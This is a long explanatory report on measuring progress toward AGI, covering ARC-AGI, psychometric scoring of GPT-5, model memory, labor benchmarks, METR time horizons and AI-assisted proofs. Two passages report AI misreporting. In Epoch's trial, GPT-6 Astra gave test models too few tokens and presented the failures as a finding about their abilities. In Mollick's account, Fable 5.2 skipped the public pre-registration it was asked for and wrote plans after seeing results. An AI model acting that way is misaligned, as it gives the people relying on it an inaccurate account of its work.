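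The first reason answers the charge that ARC Prize moved the goalposts after losing, but it isn't an argument about Astra. The second is stronger, because ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire *any* skill that a human can, and 55 games that take a few minutes each are a narrow sample of human learning. Learning a language or a trade takes months, with each lesson building on earlier ones, and ARC-AGI-3 tests that kind of learning only across the levels of a single game.

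ARC Prize gives a third reason, though it does not emphasize it. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and no model had done so by December 2026. This reason is weaker than it looks, because people would probably also fail if they lost their memory between moves.

The results are still evidence against the older claim that language models only retrieve patterns from their training data and cannot adapt to anything new. Astra worked out the rules and goals of private games that ARC Prize had deliberately made unlike the public ones. Training on similar games may explain part of its speed, but each game had its own mechanics, which Astra had to discover during play.

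ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. That could change what the series measures. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people could do things that the best models could not. Many people would struggle to produce a new idea on demand, so a model's failure on ARC-AGI-4 will be evidence that it falls short of human-level AGI only if untrained people can pass.

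## How do models compare with people across the range of mental abilities?

In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on a test of general intelligence modelled on the ones psychologists give to people. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new memories. No model released in 2026 has a full set of scores yet. Newer results suggest that models have improved in several areas where GPT-5 was weak, but they still retain little from ordinary use, except through records that software keeps for them.

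### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Later psychologists found clusters of more closely related abilities within it. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with the speed of comparing shapes.

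The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges these findings in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). Nearly all the major IQ tests of the past three decades follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and divided each domain into narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction (finding a hidden rule) is worth 4%, deduction 2%, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2%, planning 1% and adaptation 1%. In one sample question on theory of mind, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. For adaptation, they suggest the Wisconsin Card Sorting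 Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 earned full marks for theory of mind and none for adaptation.

The table gives the scores for each domain out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
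| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | reaction time, tasks with images or sound |
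| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Most of the rest come from reasoning and mathematics. Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because the model beats most people at some tasks and fails at others that almost anyone can do.

The 57% is a share of available marks, so it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people. Hendrycks and colleagues specified the tasks and left the grading to human judgement. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it allows two graders to disagree. Their standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. They say that 100% represents somebody who has mastered every area tested, and many graduates could not keep a beat or solve a calculus problem.

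### Newer evidence on GPT-5's weak points

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests provide some of the missing information.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules are also unstated, is good evidence of progress in adaptation. For vision, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. But ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't cover the visual reasoning tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero, such as imagining how a flat shape would look when folded.

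Astra also keeps track of very long texts. In a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of about 500,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for Sol. This result would hardly change the working memory score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for text and lost its points on sounds, images and video.

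Progress in reducing hallucinations, or invented facts, varies by model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing for them by asking what strategy Napoleon used in his South African campaign, which never took place. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucinations with AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to VentureBeat. The firm's hallucination rate is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On OpenAI's own hallucination benchmark, the rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for the first Astra, but that test seems to concern what a model claims about its own capabilities.

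OpenAI's launch results include a test of reading printed music but no tests of reaction time or of hearing music or rhythm, so they don't show whether Astra has closed those gaps.

### Can strengths make up for a zero?

The total score is an arithmetic mean. With each domain scored out of 100, GPT-5's total is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

In this sum, an excellent score in mathematics makes up for a zero in memory storage. Fourati objects that mental abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits what a person or machine can do with the rest. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, reflects this better because a single zero makes the result zero.

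Both are members of a family of means,

M_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

where s_i is the score in each of n domains and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 scores about 49%. Negative values are stricter still. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He used a slightly earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

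The lower figures look more exact than they are. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0. With the final scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives about 15% and using a hundredth gives about 39%, but no memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth.

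The choice of mean also strongly affects how large an improvement looks. Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% on memory storage. This raised the arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60%, but the true geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which was about 10% or 18% depending on the version. The match was probably a coincidence. Astra has since come close to full marks on those puzzles, although its weights, like GPT-5's, don't change during use.

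The definition can be applied without either mean, because only 100% counts as AGI and a zero in any domain rules it out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores to track progress. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of "amnesia".

### Why a model's weights stay fixed

The memory storage tasks are ordinary ones, such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation, summarising the ending of a novel draft the model read the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the domain.

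The obvious solution is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after release. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights and its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to answer 2 for (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Its developers then train it to answer 3 for (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on that answer, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The model now gets (1, 0) right but answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, but training on the new example alone does not find them.

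IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which in the small model would lead training to 3 and −1. Another approach, regularisation, limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. In a well-known version from DeepMind, elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

new error + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (w_i − w_i,old)²

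where F_i estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on weight i, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. This can end in a compromise. If the penalty is as strong as the pressure to learn, the first weight of the small model stops at 2, and both answers are wrong by 1. Dynamic architectures, the third approach, add new weights for new skills and leave more of the old ones alone.

The brain seems to divide learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Current language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus in their weights.

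Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A model's benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests apply to one set of weights, so once the weights change, nobody can be sure that those results still hold. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, made a similar point to the company and added that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Developers would also have to decide whose lessons to accept, because if millions of people share one set of weights, a mistake or a secret from one customer could reach all the others.

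### Memory outside the weights

Instead of changing the weights, developers store information elsewhere and put it back into the model's context when it is needed. Most systems combine several of these methods:

| Method | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | gives the model the full record each time | costs grow with length, and the record may stop fitting |
| Compaction | replaces a long record with a summary | the summary can omit details that matter later |
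| Saved notes | stores what the model chooses to write down | the model has to judge in advance what will matter |
| Retrieval | searches stored records for relevant passages | the search can miss something the model needs |

OpenAI changed how its coding tool, Codex, combines these methods when it released Astra. Earlier models relied on compaction in long sessions, and each summary could leave out why an attempted repair had failed. When its context fills up, Astra can keep notes and start again from them. It can also search the earlier contexts, so it can still recover a test result it didn't write down.

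Researchers disagree about whether this counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a strength, such as reading a very long text, hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. On their view, software that reliably retrieves last week's shopping list has remembered it, just as a person who recalls the list has.

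Their view is more convincing for facts than for skills. A new accountant may look up the firm's rules at first, but after a year applies them from memory and notices when a figure seems odd. A model with saved notes has to reread the rules at the start of each job, and it improves only as far as the notes can express what it learned. Tests of agents that rely on stored experience give mixed results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights stored lessons from feedback on their work. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 then succeeded on some tasks they had failed before, but failed all four attempts at others, whichever kind of stored material they had.

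### Attempts to update the weights in use

Several research teams have tried to build models that keep learning after release by updating their weights. Google's Nested Learning, from late 2025, treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones pick up more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. A prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard Transformer and did well at finding details in long documents. Goodhart told IBM that these results suggested that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce forgetting, but did not solve it.

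*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights from feedback on its work and replays stored experiences so that the model learns more from each one. The paper also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger. If this holds for the leading models, which are very large, methods that work on small models may not transfer to them.

In a more basic experiment, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and tested whether they could still use the earlier facts after later updates. Models recite a new fact more easily than they use it. For example, a model might repeat that a bridge has closed but still send a delivery across it. Later training also overwrites old behaviour, roughly in proportion to how much it changes the weights. In some cases, though, a model stopped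 using a fact in its answers but still gave that fact a higher probability than before learning it, so part of the problem may be retrieving facts that the weights still hold.

*In-Cell Learning* tries to avoid the certification problem by letting a model update its weights in sequence while the released file stays the same. It supports one of the eight steps in its argument with a proof and six with measurements, but the last is still open.

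In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose a different design that combines learning from observation with learning from action, under a controller that manages both, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. Children switch between watching and trying in this way without anyone planning the lessons.

Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. Models can now work for much longer without losing track, and they can use notes and searches to keep many facts between sessions. But the memory improvement OpenAI advertised for Astra came from better records, and the mid-2026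 studies on updating models' weights still treat forgetting as a problem to solve. Models are now closer to people at retaining information that someone can write down and look up, but they are still far behind in skills that improve with months of experience.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed another way to compare models with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting distraction). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

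Testing would have three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

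A system that beat 720 of 1,000 people at reasoning and 90 at learning would be at the 72nd percentile for reasoning and the 9th for learning. These scores form a profile and are not averaged, so a high score in one faculty doesn't obscure a low score in another.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10) would meet this standard. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fall short. A system could therefore fall short without being more uneven than a typical adult.

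Google DeepMind has not published a profile of any real system. When it announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues said that learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition had the fewest tests. They offered $200,000 in prizes in a public contest to design new tests for these abilities.

The nearest substitute, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers only part of the range. The researchers tested 18 models, up to GPT-5, on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and awareness of their situation, and gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. In one metacognition task, the test taker answers difficult questions and says how confident they are in each answer. A test taker who is 80% confident in each of 50 answers should get about 40 right, and loses marks for getting only 30.

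The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall, and the median model scored 57.9. Engineers averaged 66.7, PhD students 65.8 and school pupils 62.7. Most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. The best model's lead over the engineers is far too small to mean much with 12 people in each group, and the groups are very different from the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want.

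### Is there one general factor in models?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Krakauer looked for the same correlation in AI by treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people, and 14 existing benchmarks as the tests they took. More than half the scores were missing.

The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test takers as possible. In the simplest case, where every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, this sum accounts for a share of

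(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With four tests, the share is 92.5% if r is 0.9 and 55% if r is 0.4. When the share is high, a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on the rest.

On five benchmarks of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60%. Part of the difference arises because a model from 2025 is better than one from 2023 at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77%.

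Krakauer also used four of the benchmarks to compare periods. The share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the seven that followed, and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. He interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. That may be right, but as he acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish it. The newest models were also close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate and could also explain the fall.

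A strong general factor suggests that common causes, such as size and similar training data, raise many scores together. It would not show that a model has every ability a person has. None of the four or five benchmarks behind these figures tests hearing or lasting memory. If every model scored zero on a test of memory storage, that test could not affect the factor, because its scores would not vary between models.

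### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A psychologist can draw conclusions about someone's memory in general from a short memory test, because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others. Models' abilities may not be correlated in the same way. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CogBattery* with 54 openly available models, using 13 tasks from human psychology adapted to text.

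In one task, letters appear one at a time, and the test taker says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. In the Stroop task, the test taker names a colour and ignores a word that names a different colour. The models' results differed greatly from people's:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Correct when repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |
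| Ordinary non-matching letters wrongly called a match | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Correct when word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |

This is partly because the tasks change when they become text. The digits stay in the model's context, so repeating them is closer to copying than remembering. Both people and models did worse with conflicting colours than with matching ones, but the models made far more errors.

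Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into the groups psychologists use, such as working memory and metacognition. These groups predicted the scores of models from families the researchers had left out no better than random groups did. A model's good score on one working memory task therefore gives little special reason to expect a good score on another, an inference that human tests depend on.

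These results may not apply to the strongest models. Of the 54 models, 51 answered without written reasoning, and the three that reasoned first were better than people at telling true matches from near misses. But larger models were not consistently closer to human behaviour, so increasing model size alone may not remove the difference.

The objection is most serious when a researcher draws conclusions about a broad ability from a few puzzles, and less so when people need the task itself done. A system that can't recall yesterday's shopping list has a practical limitation, whatever psychologists would call the missing ability. A failure can still mislead, since some models have failed the letter-matching task because they misunderstood the instructions.

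Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it from start to finish on the work it will do.

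## Can models do the work that people are paid to do?

A system can have a wide range of mental abilities without producing work that anyone would pay for. As Business Standard points out, the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every step. In late 2026, the best models match or beat professionals at many well-specified tasks, but a person still has to correct or finish most entire jobs.

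### Set tasks and complete projects

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief from a set of files. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%, and by the end of that year OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

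OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can lose rank because its competitors improved, so the lower rank doesn't show that Astra is worse at office work, but it doesn't support the idea of a sudden leap either.

A high GDPval score also doesn't mean a model could hold the job. The model receives complete instructions and all the files it needs, and somebody else has already decided what the client wants.

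The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators compare the model's files with the ones the professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

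When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5%. The later figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The newest of these results is from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the current best rate is probably higher. To help the models do well, the testers gave each one up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out.

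One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

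An evaluator could catch that only by opening the 3D file, which is one reason AI graders are unreliable here. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. It ranked models nearly correctly but greatly overstated how much work they could do.

The index has no score for a second group of freelancers. Another competent designer would not match the original professional every time, so human-level performance is probably well below 100%. But it is unlikely to be near 16%, because the standard is work that a reasonable client would accept.

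### How METR's time horizon works

The nonprofit METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three steps:

1. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task, most of which involve software.
2. It has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
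3. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon. A stricter version uses 80%.

Ballerano (2026) stresses in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that the hours measure how long a task takes a person. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. The 50% chance of success is an average over tasks, so the model may always succeed at some and always fail at others.

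The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task length. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, h was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^k = 4, and k is about 0.585. The rest of the curve follows from these two numbers.

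| Human time for the task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, meaning that the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The model has some chance of completing a week's work, but an employer who wanted 99% reliability would have to limit it to tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is extrapolated far beyond anything METR tested, but it shows why a model can have a long 50% horizon and still need human supervision.

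*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' time horizon (the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a person) had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

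The longest estimates are the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the others. By September, according to Ballerano, the tests could not give reliable results above 16 hours because the best models succeeded at nearly all the long tasks available. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these are also estimates.

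### Office workflows

Two other benchmarks test agents on office work with several steps. AutomationBench requires an agent to complete a business process across different applications. Agents' Last Exam covers longer professional work, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with outcomes that can be verified. OpenAI published these scores when it launched Astra:

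| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | – | 59.3% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, but still failed more often than it succeeded. The improvement is strong evidence of progress towards the autonomy in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

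Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives Astra a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1% on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI's figure of 59.3% matches neither number, so the two organisations probably used different versions or scoring rules. Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. The gap between pass rates and scores suggests that agents often get most of a task right but not all of it.

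### Why complete jobs are harder

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

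The missing 35% was often the hard part. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was so crowded that it was hard to understand. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested newer models, and none of the six in that round met the standard for an employee either.

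On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so METR's curve does not fit the results. The models could not do some jobs that take a professional a short time, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they took only a few minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well models can do an architect's or an animator's work.

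Even in software research, models do worse on ordinary tasks than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

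The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine forecasts based on METR's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that discrepancy arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A threefold gap is still large, and it is in the expected direction, because a benchmark task has clear instructions and an automatic check,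 whereas a colleague's request may have neither.

### What Claude Fable 5.2 did and did not notice

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, before its public launch. His account in One Useful Thing is one person's experience with tasks he chose, but it illustrates the model's poor judgment in otherwise very good work.

Mollick gave Fable a single prompt asking it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were no public instructions, so Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games. From another single prompt, it made a short film with a twist ending, entirely in code. Mollick thought the film matched the work of a human expert who could use only code.

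He also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had produced it. But he stopped before the business opened, so the trial shows that Fable can plan and prepare a business but not whether it can run one.

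The faults were clearest when Mollick asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable produced pages on the 35 major works Auden had assigned. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. When Mollick complained, it made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes.

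A research paper written by Fable had similar weaknesses. Fable found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick rated the first draft above what he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it was 182 pages long because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had asked Fable to register its methods publicly before starting, but it kept plans only in its own files and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

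Mollick admits that some of these faults may have come from his vague instructions. But clients are often vague, and asking the right question or guessing what they would dislike is part of most professional jobs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar split in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

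### Mathematical research

Mathematicians are paid to prove theorems, and models have proved some that no person had managed to prove. The amount of human guidance varied by result.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under these equations, or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

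How independently they did so is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the harder case, in which there is no outside force, with a great deal of help from AI. Terence Tao described that result on his blog, and a computer can check a version of the proof.

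Alpöge was also responsible for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which he completed in collaboration with Claude, according to NDTV (2026). The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, including complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that this error is at most about 550, and it gives the same kind of guarantee for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

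The third result concerns the smooth Poincaré conjecture that there are no "exotic" spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere matches an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Two spaces match continuously if one can be deformed into the other without tearing or gluing. They match smoothly if the correspondence also has no corners or creases, so that calculus works the same way on both. Exotic spheres exist in some dimensions, and John Milnor found the first, in seven dimensions, in 1956. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing four-dimensional exotic spheres in six papers dated 4 December 2026.

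Models have also made smaller contributions to long-running human research. For more than a decade, the best result on prime gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann reduced the bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186.

Proof suits these systems because a computer can check it. The main result on exotic spheres is written in Lean, a programming language in which software confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A checker provides a clear score for reinforcement learning, and it also makes large numbers of attempts worthwhile. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

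1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

A checker makes it easy to find a correct proof, whereas a person would otherwise have to pick about ten correct proofs out of 10,000 that may look equally convincing. A reliable check has the same advantage for OpenAI's agents, although they did more than make independent guesses. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

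### Who decides what to investigate?

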